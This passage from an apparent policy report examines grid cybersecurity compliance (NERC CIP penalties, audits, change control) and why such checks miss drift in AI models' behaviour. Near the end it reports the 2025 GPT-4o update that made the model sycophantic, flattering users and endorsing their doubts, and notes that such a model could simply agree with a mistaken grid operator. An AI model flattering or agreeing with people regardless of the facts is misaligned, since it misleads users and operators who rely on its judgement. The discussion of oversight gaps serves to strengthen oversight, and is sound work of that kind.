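Suppose a utility could save $300,000 over a three-year audit cycle by neglecting the security of a few remote devices. In the earlier sampling example, an auditor who checked 30 of 500 devices had a 46% chance of finding at least one of ten bad ones. The penalty would have to exceed about $652,000 ($300,000 ÷ 0.46) to make neglect unprofitable. A $79,000 fine, the average per violation in the 2019 settlement, would deter the utility only from skipping work that cost less than about $36,000.

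Credit for self-reporting complicates the calculation. If the fine is $800,000 when the auditor finds a violation, the expected penalty is 0.46 × $800,000, or $368,000, which deters neglect because it exceeds the $300,000 the utility would save. A utility that discovers a violation before the audit does better to stay silent if self-reporting halves the fine to $400,000, but does better to report it if the fine falls to $200,000. With the lower fine, however, the utility could also deliberately neglect compliance, save the $300,000, report the violation just before the audit and come out $100,000 ahead.

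The reduced fine, Fₛ, therefore has to satisfy

C < Fₛ < p × F.

In this example, the discounted penalty must be between $300,000 and $368,000, a discount of about 54% to 62%. A smaller discount discourages confession, and a larger one makes deliberate neglect profitable.

Under NERC's actual system, most violations carry no fine, so fines alone can't satisfy this condition. Mandatory mitigation partly makes up for this. If doing the neglected work and adding new controls costs the utility more than the $300,000 it saved, it gains nothing by waiting, even without a fine. A Regional Entity can also refuse leniency to a company that broke a rule on purpose. Most violations are probably accidents, and for those it makes sense to encourage prompt confession, because the utility fixes the problem sooner.

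Utilities also have reasons to comply that the formula leaves out. A break-in could damage their own equipment, and they can often recover security spending from customers through electricity rates, which lowers their net cost of compliance. Naming violators would add to the penalty if they lost the trust of customers or investors, but NERC's secrecy policy removes most of that pressure.

None of these adjustments helps with a safeguard that the rules don't require, such as the ice-storm test of the adviser. F is zero for such a safeguard, so the expected penalty would stay at zero even with annual audits or a higher statutory maximum.

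## What research says about compliance and actual risk

A penalty can make a utility obey a rule, but harm falls only if obeying the rule reduces the risk. In checkbox compliance, the utility meets the letter of the rule and has the documents to prove it, but the danger is as great as before. Sociologists have tried to explain this since the 1970s, and researchers in several industries have tested whether compliance reduces harm.

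### Why obeying a rule can leave the risk unchanged

Meyer and Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations often adopt a formal structure because outsiders regard it as proper. The structure brings them legitimacy, and with it money and support, whether or not it improves the work. If it would interfere with the work, people quietly keep the two separate. For example, a utility could set up an AI governance committee to reassure its board, insurer and regulator. The committee might meet every quarter and approve a policy while the control room went on using its AI adviser as before. Nobody has to be dishonest, and the committee's members may well believe in what they are doing.

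In that example, people ignore the policy. Bromley and Powell, in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), described a different problem, means-ends decoupling, in which people follow the policy faithfully but it has little to do with its stated purpose. They expected this decoupling to spread as outside monitoring grew. A utility that carefully runs the CIP-010 security test after every update of the adviser has this problem, because the test doesn't check the advice.

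An auditor can catch a utility that ignores its own policy, and a fine may change the utility's behaviour, but neither helps when the utility already follows a rule that doesn't address the hazard.

Power's *The Audit Society* (1997) explains that auditors can't watch everything an organisation does, so they examine its systems of control, and the organisation learns to arrange its work so that it leaves evidence. Suppose a utility promises that an operator will review all of the adviser's suggestions, and adds a "reviewed" button to the screen. At 288 suggestions a day, the button would produce about 105,000 records a year. An auditor could confirm that every suggestion had a record, but couldn't tell from the records whether the operator had checked the line flows first or clicked without reading.

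These theories explain why a gap between compliance and actual safety might appear, but we need evidence to know how large it is and how often compliance fails to reduce risk. Practices that organizations adopt for show can also become useful later. For example, an engineer at a utility might find an unpatched server by using a list of software that the utility compiled for its auditors.

### Security problems under full compliance

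*Compliance Cautions* (Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, 2020) provides the most direct evidence on the CIP standards. Six researchers read three security standards line by line, assuming that an organisation did exactly what each one required and nothing more. The standards were CIP-007-6 (the grid rule on system security), Publication 1075 (the US tax agency's rules for protecting tax data) and PCI DSS (the payment card industry's standard). The researchers recorded every passage that would still leave a security problem and discarded any they couldn't all agree on. Four compliance experts then judged a sample of the problems, in which the most serious ones were deliberately over-represented.

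| Standard | Controls | Problems found | Problems the experts judged | Confirmed | Plausible | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax data (Publication 1075) | 309 | 81 | 20 | 17 | 1 | 2 |
| Payment cards (PCI DSS) | 851 | 46 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Grid (CIP-007-6) | 79 | 21 | 9 | 1 | 7 | 1 |

The experts confirmed 36 of the 49 problems they judged, meaning that an expert had seen the problem in a real organisation. "Plausible" means that the expert had not seen the problem but thought it could occur. This result strongly supports the claim that a fully compliant organisation can be insecure, although only one of the 36 confirmed problems concerned CIP.

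The confirmed CIP problem was that utilities had to keep security logs for only 90 days, although skilled intruders can stay in a network for years. The grid expert, who had helped write many of the CIP standards, said the period was short because many grid devices have little storage and utilities are reluctant to add a central log server. Intruders could attack the server, and auditors could penalise the utility over it. The same minimum would be too short for the control-room adviser. If a utility kept the adviser's suggestions for only 90 days, an engineer investigating a January ice storm in May would find nothing.

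The researchers gave their highest risk rating to a problem with software patches, which can cause an outage if nobody tests them first. They found no requirement in the CIP standards to keep a realistic test environment. This slightly understates CIP-010, which requires a test environment for changes to high-impact systems, though a patch could pass the security test there and still shut down a plant.

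Seven of the 21 problems in CIP-007 involved vague terms such as "when feasible", and none of the 21 passages specified who was responsible. CIP-007 had about as many problems per control (27%) as the tax rules (26%), and far more than the payment card rules (5%). Stevens and colleagues still judged CIP-007 the strongest of the three. Only one of its problems would lead directly to exposed data or a compromised system, compared with 37 in the tax rules.

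Some requirements made security worse. The tax rules required people to change their passwords regularly, which encourages them to write the new ones down near their desks. The payment card standard required assessors to do extra checks if a company had automated monitoring, so a company could avoid the risk of failing those checks by not having any. The grid expert saw a similar incentive in NERC's penalties. A utility that takes extra precautions may discover violations it would otherwise have missed and be fined for them.

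The study has important limits as evidence about the grid. One expert judged nine CIP problems from experience, while the two tax experts could inspect their own network. The CIP expert also said that other CIP standards fill some of the gaps in CIP-007, and he thought the problems were less likely to cause trouble than the researchers did. More fundamentally, the researchers counted weaknesses in documents and had no data on break-ins. A standard with many weaknesses can still make the companies that follow it much safer.

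Many organisations do more than a standard requires. *Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022) examines the measures they add to fill real or perceived gaps. New York City's cyber agency, which took part in the 2020 study, had a board that reviewed every software change and an alarm for any new device on the network, neither of which the tax rules required. The grid expert had seen some facilities replace more obsolete equipment than the standard required and others follow it exactly as written, so both kinds could have a clean compliance record.

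### Breaches at hospitals

Research on hospitals comes closer to measuring harm, because it uses counts of data breaches. In *Meaningful Healthcare Security* (2018), Kwon and Johnson studied a US programme that paid hospitals to adopt electronic health records. To qualify, a hospital had to attest that it met a set of standards, including an analysis of its security risks. Kwon and Johnson matched hospitals that had attested with similar ones that had not, and compared how their breaches changed over time.

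Hospitals that attested had fewer breaches by outsiders in the short term, but no further improvement the following year. Accidental breaches by their own staff rose at first and fell later. Attestation had no detectable effect on deliberate breaches by insiders. Compliance seemed to help, but the benefit depended on the kind of breach and how long after attestation it was measured. A requirement to analyse security risks could plausibly lead a hospital to close an open route into its network, but it is much less likely to stop a nurse with legitimate access from looking up a neighbour's records.

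*Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (2014), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, found that hospitals that invested in security before a breach had fewer later failures than those that invested in response to one. The benefit was smaller when the investment came from outside pressure. One possible reason is that hospitals under a mandate buy what it lists, rather than the measures they would have chosen to address their own weaknesses.

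Neither study was a randomised experiment, and hospitals that comply early may be better managed in other ways. Both count only breaches that somebody noticed and reported. The temporary rise in accidental breaches could mean that new record systems confused staff, or that hospitals had become better at spotting mistakes. The grid's incident reports have the same weakness, and there are far fewer incidents to analyse.

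### Workplace inspections that reduced injuries

The best evidence that enforcing rules can prevent harm comes from workplace safety, where injuries are common enough to count. From 1996 to 2006, California's safety agency randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency had not chosen.

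Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected firms relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The average remaining injury therefore cost about 18% less, so inspections may have been most effective at preventing severe injuries. Levine (2012) told a congressional subcommittee that the improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied. They found no sign that inspections reduced employment, sales or the firms' chances of survival.

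The study measured injuries using workers' compensation claims rather than the injury logs that firms must keep, because inspections give firms no new reason to report claims differently. Inspectors often find the logs incomplete and order better record-keeping, so recorded injuries can rise after an inspection even as the workplace becomes safer. After the federal safety agency heavily fined a few large plants for poor records in the late 1980s, the injury rates that very large manufacturing plants reported more than doubled. A regulator that measured an AI system's failures only through utilities' own reports would have the same problem.

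The study was not quite a randomised trial, because the researchers didn't know the full list from which the agency had drawn its names and had to build the comparison group by matching. Inspectors also had some discretion over which visits to carry out. The U.S. Department of Labor therefore rated the study's causal evidence as moderate, but accepted that inspections probably explained at least part of the fall in injuries.

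The same three researchers later studied a true lottery that the federal safety agency used from 2001 to 2010 to choose which of 13,251 hazardous workplaces to inspect. According to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, being chosen reduced serious injuries by 3% over the inspection year and the three years after it. If inspections had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time, so the result fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

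The 3% probably understates an inspection's effect, because about a fifth of the workplaces chosen for inspection never received one, and about a quarter of those not chosen received one in the following three years. Adjusting for the missed visits raises the figure to 4%, or 0.8 fewer serious injuries per inspection. Each inspection cost the agency about $3,400, or $4,250 per serious injury avoided, not counting what employers spent on repairs. Inspections would be good value even if the true effect were half as large.

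Other research mostly agrees, though the size of the effect varies widely. In *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health*, Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues (2026) combined studies from Europe and North America and found that the risk of injury was 25% lower at inspected workplaces (95% confidence interval 3% to 43% lower). Many of these studies were not randomised, so the lottery's smaller figure deserves more weight. Earlier reviews that Schubert and colleagues summarise suggest that inspections work better when they focus on particular hazards, and that the first visit helps most.

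A safety inspector can see an unguarded saw and order the firm to fit a guard, which keeps hands away from the blade. A CIP auditor who finds an open route through a firewall is in a similar position. But an auditor who finds a complete set of approvals for the adviser's software has not seen any hazard in the software itself.

### Changing who chose and paid the auditors

Even a good rule will do little if the inspector has a reason to report that all is well. In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants with high pollution potential had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. A plant could choose an auditor who would give it a good report, and some auditors charged less than the cost of taking the readings. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year test of a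 different arrangement on 473 plants, conducted with the regulator.

In each of two regions, half the plants entered the new system at random. It made four changes:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

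Under the old system, auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit. The repeat measurements showed that auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant. For particulates, a harmful air pollutant, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, while the true figure was 59%, according to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully at the plants where the new rules applied, so better incentives explain the result more convincingly than better auditors do.

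Average pollution from the plants also fell by a modest 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so those plants faced the greatest risk from an honest report. Without the threat of those penalties, truthful audits might have improved the data without reducing pollution.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed, and the results may not carry over to other industries. NERC's system already avoids the worst fault of the old audit system, because a utility can't choose its Regional Entity's auditors. Voluntary AI assessments lack this protection. A utility that wanted an outside opinion on its adviser would normally choose and pay the assessor, and decide whether anyone else saw the report.

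### New York City's audit law for hiring software

New York City has tried compulsory audits of AI itself. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain automated hiring tools that have not had a bias audit within the past year, according to testimony from the city department that enforces the law (Mayuga, 2025). An independent auditor must calculate how often the tool favours applicants of each sex and race. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

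A few months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search for these documents as job seekers would, spending up to half an hour on each employer. Among 391 employers, the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of these employers, 124 had no job open in the city at the time, but the other 267 had published only 14 reports and 12 notices.

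The figures don't show whether the roughly 95% of employers with no report broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could therefore use the same software and only one would need an audit. An employer with no report might use no such tool, might have decided that its tool was exempt, or might be hiding a bad result. Outsiders can't tell whether a missing report is a violation, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

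A utility has similar room for judgement when it classifies its adviser under CIP-002. But a NERC auditor can challenge that decision, whereas the students could only look at websites.

The published audits were also mostly favourable. They report an "impact ratio", one group's selection rate divided by that of the most favoured group. A common rule of thumb treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning, and only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below it. But several auditors told researchers in a companion study that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it, so the unpublished audits may be the ones with bad results. The law doesn't prohibit a tool with a low ratio, but publishing that ratio could help an applicant sue under other laws.

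*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers all the published audits that could be found up to November 2024, 116 in total. The researchers found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Many of the audits lacked demographic data for some applicants, which can hide a disparity. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, for an impact ratio of 0.9, and another 60 applicants didn't state their sex. If the tool selected 12 of 20 men and eight of 40 women in that group, the true rates would be 62 of 120 men and 53 of 140 women. The ratio would be about 0.73, below the warning level, even though the auditor had done the arithmetic correctly.

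In December 2025, the state comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law. The city had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one potential violation, while the comptroller's reviewers found at least 17 at the same companies, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office about possible violations. It also relied heavily on complaints, yet 75% of the comptroller's test calls to the city hotline never reached the department.

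Cunningham and Witt (2026) note in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* that the department received very few complaints and did not check whether its system was capturing them. Complaints were bound to be a weak source of information, because an applicant who receives a rejection email rarely knows that software made the decision, just as a customer whose power goes out would not know that an operator had followed a model's advice. The department has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including demonstrations of the tools where appropriate.

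None of this research measured whether hiring became fairer. The law might have led some employers to drop a biased tool, and one employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in the city. But a report can be missing for many reasons, so nobody can say whether discrimination rose or fell.

### Three conditions for reducing harm

Compliance reduced harm most clearly in California and Gujarat. In both places, someone could measure the harm, the inspector did not depend on the firm, and the inspector's demands had a known link to the harm. No study varied these conditions one at a time, so their importance is inferred from a few cases in very different industries. They help explain why the New York law has so few demonstrable results.

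| Case | Measurable outcome | Independent inspector | Known link from control to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| California workplaces | Yes, injury claims | Yes, state inspectors | Strong for physical hazards |
| Gujarat plants, new system | Yes, pollution readings | Yes, assigned and checked | Strong, since the rule limits the pollution itself |
| New York hiring tools | Partly, with missing data | Weak, since employers hire the auditors and the city checked little | Weak, since the law requires disclosure and not a fairer tool |
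| Access to a grid AI model | Poor, few reported break-ins | Yes, under CIP | Good for tampering |
| Advice from a grid AI model | Good for forecasts, poor for rare emergencies | None under CIP | Uncertain |

How well the grid can measure the outcome depends on the AI system. ERCOT can compare a forecast of battery charge with what the batteries actually hold two hours later, and it can do so every hour of the year. The control-room adviser is harder to judge, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the operator had ignored a suggestion. Outages themselves are too rare to be much use. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 9.4% reduction, the size of the effect in California, at the usual 5% significance level, a trial would need a comparison group with about

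(1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 + 0.906) ÷ 0.094² ≈ 1,700 outages.

With the 2% yearly chance of an outage from the opening example, that is about 85,000 years of operation by a single utility. A trial with 400 utilities, half of them inspected, would last more than 400 years. A safeguard that halved the number of outages could be detected in about 12 years, but by then the utilities would have replaced the model several times. Any practical measure has to use frequent events, such as forecast errors, voltages outside their limits or wrong answers in a simulator.

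Inspection of the grid is more independent, at least for the matters that CIP covers. CIP doesn't cover the quality of the adviser's advice, so the only people likely to test it are the utility, its vendor and consultants one of them has hired. An independent inspector would also need the skill to recognise a bad result. New York's department could have asked the city's technology experts for help but often didn't.

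The evidence that controls reduce harm is good for access rules and weaker for safeguards on the model's behaviour. Nobody has shown how far outages would fall if the adviser were tested in simulated ice storms, and human review depends on whether a tired operator on a night shift still questions the adviser's recommendations. A regulator could require either safeguard and inspect it rigorously without knowing how much harm it prevents.

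## Why change control can miss a change in behaviour

Suppose the utility does test its control-room adviser in simulated ice storms, and the adviser passes. The result stays useful only while the adviser behaves as it did in the test. A learned system's advice can change or become less suited to the grid, whether or not anyone changes the system's files, and this is called behaviour drift. The CIP standard most likely to detect it is CIP-010, which controls changes to the grid's computers, but that standard applies only to what it defines as a change.

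### What CIP-010 requires

The purpose of NERC's *CIP-010-4*, the version now in force, is to "prevent and detect unauthorized changes". For every high- or medium-impact system, the utility must record a baseline configuration of five kinds of item. Each item can reveal some changes to an AI model, but the model's behaviour can also change while that item stays the same.

| Baseline item | A model change it could reveal | A change in behaviour it would miss |
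|---|---|---|
| Operating system or firmware | New firmware for a device with a model built in | The model meets weather that was rare in its training data |
| Commercial or open-source software | A new release of the vendor's program, with a new model inside | The same program starts using a newer model on the vendor's servers |
| Custom software | A new version of a model that the utility trained itself | The program updates its learned numbers, which the utility treats as data |
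| Network ports that other computers can reach | The adviser's server opens a port for an outside tool | Different data arrives through a port that was already open |
| Security patches | A patch that also replaces the model | Demand changes after a data centre opens |

Before making a change that departs from the baseline, the utility must identify which CIP-005 and CIP-007 security controls the change could affect. It must authorise and document the change, check afterwards that those controls still work, and update the baseline within 30 days. On a high-impact system, it must also test the change beforehand where technically feasible. For operating systems, patches, and commercial or open-source programs, it must confirm that the software came from the real supplier and that nobody altered it on the way, if the supplier offers a way to check. This requirement does not cover custom software,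 and a utility might classify a model that a contractor trained for it as custom.

At least once every 35 days, the utility must also compare its high-impact systems with the baseline and investigate any change that nobody authorised.

These steps work well for a model that the utility keeps on its own server. Suppose the utility lists the adviser's model file in the baseline along with a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. An engineer then needs approval to install a retrained model. If the engineer skips this step, or an intruder swaps the file, the hash no longer matches and the next 35-day check should reveal the change. If operators later notice odd advice from the second week of March, and the records show that the utility installed a new model on March 9, its engineers know to check that model first and which version to restore.

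Detection can still take up to 35 days. If someone replaced the file just after a check, the adviser could make about 10,000 suggestions, at 288 a day, before the next check. Medium-impact systems don't have this check, so an unauthorised replacement there could go unnoticed for longer.

The utility also has to decide whether the model's weights belong in the baseline. A learned model usually consists of a program that does the arithmetic and a file of weights, the numbers learned in training. CIP-010-4 lists software and does not mention data. NERC's *Technical Rationale and Justification for Reliability Standard CIP-010-4* (2020) counts locally written scripts as custom software and says that other software a utility installs on purpose could count too. A weights file is not quite a program, though it largely determines what the adviser recommends. The cautious choice is to list it, but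 a utility that recorded only the program's version could reasonably argue that its baseline was complete.

### The version that drops the baseline

In Order 919, FERC approved a replacement, CIP-010-5, which ReliabilityFirst lists as mandatory from July 1, 2028. Utilities may adopt it early on any of three dates, which fall six, 12 and 18 months after the order took effect on May 26, 2026 (FERC, 2026). The first was in late November.

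The new version of NERC's standard, *CIP-010-5*, requires the utility to authorise changes that "alter the behavior of one or more cyber security controls" serving CIP-005 or CIP-007. It does not require a baseline. "Behavior" here refers to how controls such as firewalls and log-in systems behave, so the requirement does not cover an update that changes only the adviser's advice.

NERC's *Technical Rationale and Justification for Reliability Standard CIP-010-5* (2024) gives sensible reasons for the change. Modern software often runs in a container, a package that holds a program and everything it needs. A container can start on any server with room, so a list of the programs installed on each machine soon goes out of date. The drafting team did not regard updating such a list within 30 days as a security objective. It also thought the five baseline items left out important settings, such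 as those that separate virtual computers running on the same machine.

CIP-010-5 has a mixed effect on local AI models. At present, a new version of a model in the baseline always needs approval. Under CIP-010-5, a utility could decide that the new version doesn't alter any security control and so doesn't need approval. But NERC's examples of changes that may alter a control include installing or updating software, so many utilities will probably keep approving model updates. CIP-010-5 also closes the gap for custom software, because it requires utilities to check the source and integrity of any software they install when the supplier provides a way to do so.

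One of the drafting team's examples closely resembles a model update. Anti-malware programs regularly download new signatures, the patterns they use to recognise malicious files. The program stays the same, but it now blocks files it would have allowed the day before. The team considered these updates outside the new authorisation rule because they don't change how the utility has configured the program. A utility could argue that new weights for a forecasting program are the same kind of routine data.

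The argument is reasonable for signatures. Waiting for approval would leave computers exposed to new attacks, and CIP-007 separately requires a process for testing and installing signatures. The argument is weaker for weights, because no CIP standard requires a utility to test whether new weights give better forecasts.

The new standards let a utility skip certain steps if its equipment can't perform them, an exception called "per system capability". NERC's example is a "black box" device whose settings the user can barely change. A vendor could sell an AI controller as such a device, and the utility might then be unable to monitor changes to its software. FERC also worried that nobody would know how often utilities used the exception. It ordered NERC to write clear criteria for using it, require utilities to report each use and what protection they substituted, and send FERC an annual summary.

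### Five routes to a change in behaviour

A little notation helps to separate the causes of drift. Let x stand for a model's inputs, such as the temperature and the hour, and y for the outcome it tries to predict, such as demand. P(x) describes how often each set of inputs occurs. P(y|x) describes how likely each outcome is, given those inputs. Together they describe the conditions in which the model works:

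P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y|x).

A model learns from past examples of inputs x and outcomes y. If P(x) changes, the model may receive more of the inputs it handles badly. If P(y|x) changes, what it learned about familiar inputs is no longer true. Both can happen without any change to the model. Behaviour can also drift because someone, or the software itself, changes part of the AI system.

| Route | Example | What CIP-010-4 would record |
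|---|---|---|
| The inputs shift | A summer has twice as many hot hours as the training data | Nothing |
| The relation between inputs and outcomes shifts | Demand at the same temperature rises because a data centre has opened | Nothing |
| The model retrains itself | The program adjusts its weights every night | A change, if the utility lists the weights in its baseline |
| A vendor updates a hosted model | The same question goes to a newer model on the vendor's servers | Nothing, if the utility's own software stays the same |
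| Prompts, tools or data connections change | An administrator rewrites the adviser's instructions or adds a weather feed | New software or a new open port, but usually not a rewritten prompt |

CIP-010-4 therefore works best when someone at the utility installs something. This is why, in the wider mapping of safeguards to CIP rules, the approval of updates received a good grade and behaviour testing received a poor one.

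### When the inputs shift

A utility can detect a shift in P(x) by comparing recent inputs with the training data. A common measure, long used for credit-scoring models at banks, is the population stability index (PSI). The utility sorts the inputs into bins and calculates

PSI = Σ (a − e) ln(a/e),

where e is the expected share of inputs in a bin, taken from the training data, and a is the actual share now. The index is zero when every share is the same, and it grows as the shares move apart.

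Suppose that 50% of the hours in a demand model's training data were cool, 30% were mild and 20% were hot. This year the shares are 30%, 30% and 40%. The three terms are

- cool: (0.30 − 0.50) × ln(0.30/0.50) ≈ 0.102
- mild: (0.30 − 0.30) × ln(0.30/0.30) = 0
- hot: (0.40 − 0.20) × ln(0.40/0.20) ≈ 0.139

and the index is about 0.24. By a common rule of thumb, values between 0.1 and 0.25 indicate a moderate shift and anything higher indicates a large one, so this shift is close to large.

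The index doesn't measure whether the model has become less accurate. If the model's average error is 1% in cool hours, 2% in mild hours and 4% in hot ones, its overall error rises from 1.9% to 2.5% just because there are more hot hours. If the model is equally accurate at all temperatures, its error doesn't rise, but the index is still 0.24. A high index is a good reason to check the model's results, but it doesn't by itself show that the model is failing.

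### When the same inputs lead to different outcomes

More seriously, the index can be zero while the forecasts get much worse. Suppose the model predicts demand from the weather and the time of day on a system with about 10,000 MW of load, and misses by 200 MW on average, or 2%. A group of data centres then opens and draws a steady 500 MW, but nobody updates the model. The weather is the same as in the training data, so a equals e in every bin and the index is zero. But the forecasts are now about 500 MW too low at every temperature, which raises the average miss to about 5%.

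Suppose also that the forecast runs on a high-impact system, so CIP-010 applies in full. The operating system, program, model file, ports and patches are all unchanged. Over the next two years, the utility makes about 20 of its 35-day checks, and every one correctly finds no unauthorised change. If the grid operator keeps 400 MW of spare generation for forecast errors, that was once enough to cover an error twice the average size, but the average error is now more than 400 MW.

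The relation between inputs and outcomes can shift suddenly or slowly. *Globalization for Scalable Short-term Load Forecasting* (2025) describes both in the Canadian province of Alberta. Wildfires and COVID-19 lockdowns changed electricity demand abruptly. Rooftop solar panels have reduced it gradually, because a house with panels takes less power from the grid on sunny afternoons.

Prices can drift in the same way. *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (2025) compares day-ahead electricity prices in 2020, a fairly stable year, with prices in 2022, during the energy crisis. In 2022, high solar output did not consistently bring lower prices. A model that had learned to predict low prices on sunny days could have been badly wrong even when its weather data was normal.

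To detect this kind of drift, a utility has to compare predictions with outcomes. ERCOT already does this for its hourly demand forecast. It publishes the average monthly error for forecasts made three hours, six hours and a day ahead. It also publishes a "backcast", which runs its current models on the weather that occurred and compares the results with actual demand. If the forecast error rises and the backcast error stays low, the weather forecast is the likely cause. If both rise, the demand model has probably become less accurate.

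A utility could check the control-room adviser's predictions of voltage or line flow in the same way, but it would need simulations to judge many of the adviser's recommendations.

### How much real forecasts drift

The illustrative rise from 2% to 5% is larger than most published changes, but forecasts have drifted enough to matter. *Physics-Informed Fractional Load Forecasting With Memory-Aware Break Detection for Reserve Scheduling* (2026) compares eleven forecasting methods on several years of New England demand.

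| Method | Average error in 2008 | Average error in 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | 1.80% | 3.56% |
| Decision trees with lagged inputs | 1.55% | 2.14% |
| The paper's own method | 1.47% | 1.50% |

On a 10,000 MW system, the average error of the plain decision trees would have risen from 180 MW to 356 MW in one year. The recession may have contributed by reducing industrial demand. The version with lagged inputs (values from earlier hours or days) held up much better. A model that uses yesterday's demand as an input will partly adjust when a factory closes or a data centre opens, even without data on the cause. The error of the paper's own method, which includes a detector for lasting shifts in demand, hardly changed. How much a forecast drifts therefore depends a good deal on its design, which CIP-010 leaves to the utility.

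These data are old, and data centres have since made demand harder to predict. *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (2026) explains that their power use depends on things that traditional load models don't include, such as new chips, competition between AI companies and supply shortages. Developers may also propose the same project in several places, so forecasters can count it twice. The consultancy McKinsey published a projection of US data-centre capacity in March 2024, then raised it in September and again in December.

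The pattern of use within a day also differs. Household demand follows a fairly regular cycle, but an AI data centre's load can rise or fall at any hour as computing jobs start and stop. *Regime-Adaptive Weighted Ensemble Learning for Computing-Driven Dynamic Load Forecasting* (2026) reports errors below 1% over periods of minutes for a method designed for such loads, so engineers can evidently predict this demand if they build a model for it. A utility that keeps an older model won't get this benefit, even if it passes every file check.

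Grid planners also find this growth hard to predict. The *Load Forecast Accuracy Report* (2026) from PJM, which runs the grid in much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, covers large loads in its territory, mostly data centres. At the July 2025 peak, these loads drew 5,563 MW in Dominion's zone in Virginia, but PJM's 2025 forecast was 4,970 MW, about 11% too low. In American Electric Power's zone, the forecast of 1,761 MW was only 2% too high. These forecasts show how hard it is to know how much new load will have arrived by a given summer, but they are not evidence about a learned model in a control room, because PJM makes them to plan for future years and builds them from the utilities' own reports. In a June presentation, PJM's Boyd (2026) said one difficulty is predicting how quickly new sites will increase their demand, and announced that PJM would publish an accuracy report every May.

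Drift is not inevitable. *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) tracked a model that forecast processor and memory use on computers, using 16 separate series of data. Accuracy fluctuated and was poor in some weeks, but in most cases it stayed roughly constant over time. A utility therefore can't judge whether a model still works from its age or from the fact that its file hasn't changed.

### When a model retrains itself

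The obvious remedy for drift is to retrain the model on newer data. *A Benchmark for Electrical Load Forecasting Across Grid Levels* (2026) trained new models every month on some of its data so that the forecasts could follow changes in demand. A utility that did the same and listed the weights in its CIP-010-4 baseline would need 12 approvals a year, which is manageable, but a program that retrained itself every night would need 365.

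A utility in this position might switch off the nightly training, which would keep the records simple but leave the model out of date. It might instead classify the weights as data and leave them out of the baseline. Under CIP-010-5, it could also approve the nightly process once and let it run, because NERC's examples of acceptable evidence include a record that authorises a system to automate its own changes. The utility would still have to verify any security controls that the changes affected.

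Approving the process in advance makes sense if each new model is better than the last, but this isn't always true. *Systematic Evaluation of TabPFN-TS and Chronos-2 for Zero-Shot Heat Load Forecasting* (2026) tested eight models that predicted heat demand in Munich. The researchers trained one set of models once, on data from 2020, and retrained another set from scratch whenever a statistical test detected drift. The retrained models' average error was 5.0% lower in 2021 and 10.4% lower in 2022. Across 2021–2024, however, two of the eight models did worse with retraining than without it.

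Forecasting heat demand in one city differs from running a transmission grid, but the same warning applies to the grid. A week of readings from a broken sensor could make a model worse overnight, and the security checks in CIP-010 would still pass. By contrast, a pre-approved change plan for a medical device has to explain how the manufacturer will test the performance of each new version.

### When a vendor updates a hosted model

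A utility that uses a model on a vendor's servers may have no file to check. Its computer holds a small program that sends a question and displays the answer. If the vendor replaces the model, the program's version and the open ports stay the same, so the CIP-010-4 baseline is still accurate.

Such a replacement can change the answers. Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave the same questions to two versions of GPT-4 released three months apart (*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, 2023). Accuracy at deciding whether a number was prime fell from 84% in the older version to 51% in the newer one. The newer version also put extra formatting marks around the code it wrote, so less of that code could be run without editing. A hosted grid model could cause a similar problem without becoming less capable, if another program read its answers and could not handle a new format.

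In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because the model's behaviour had changed. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, and users soon found the model far too agreeable. It flattered them, and it could endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to restore the previous version on April 28.

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. According to the company's own account, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), its automated tests generally looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of OpenAI's release checks specifically tested for excessive agreement, and the company released the update.

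An agreeable model could be dangerous in a control room because an operator who suspected the wrong line and asked it for a second opinion might simply get agreement. Change records kept under CIP-010 would not have included the GPT-4o update at a utility that used ChatGPT through a browser. Even mandatory behaviour tests of hosted models every 35 days would probably have missed it, because a test had only about a 9% chance of falling within the three days the update was live.

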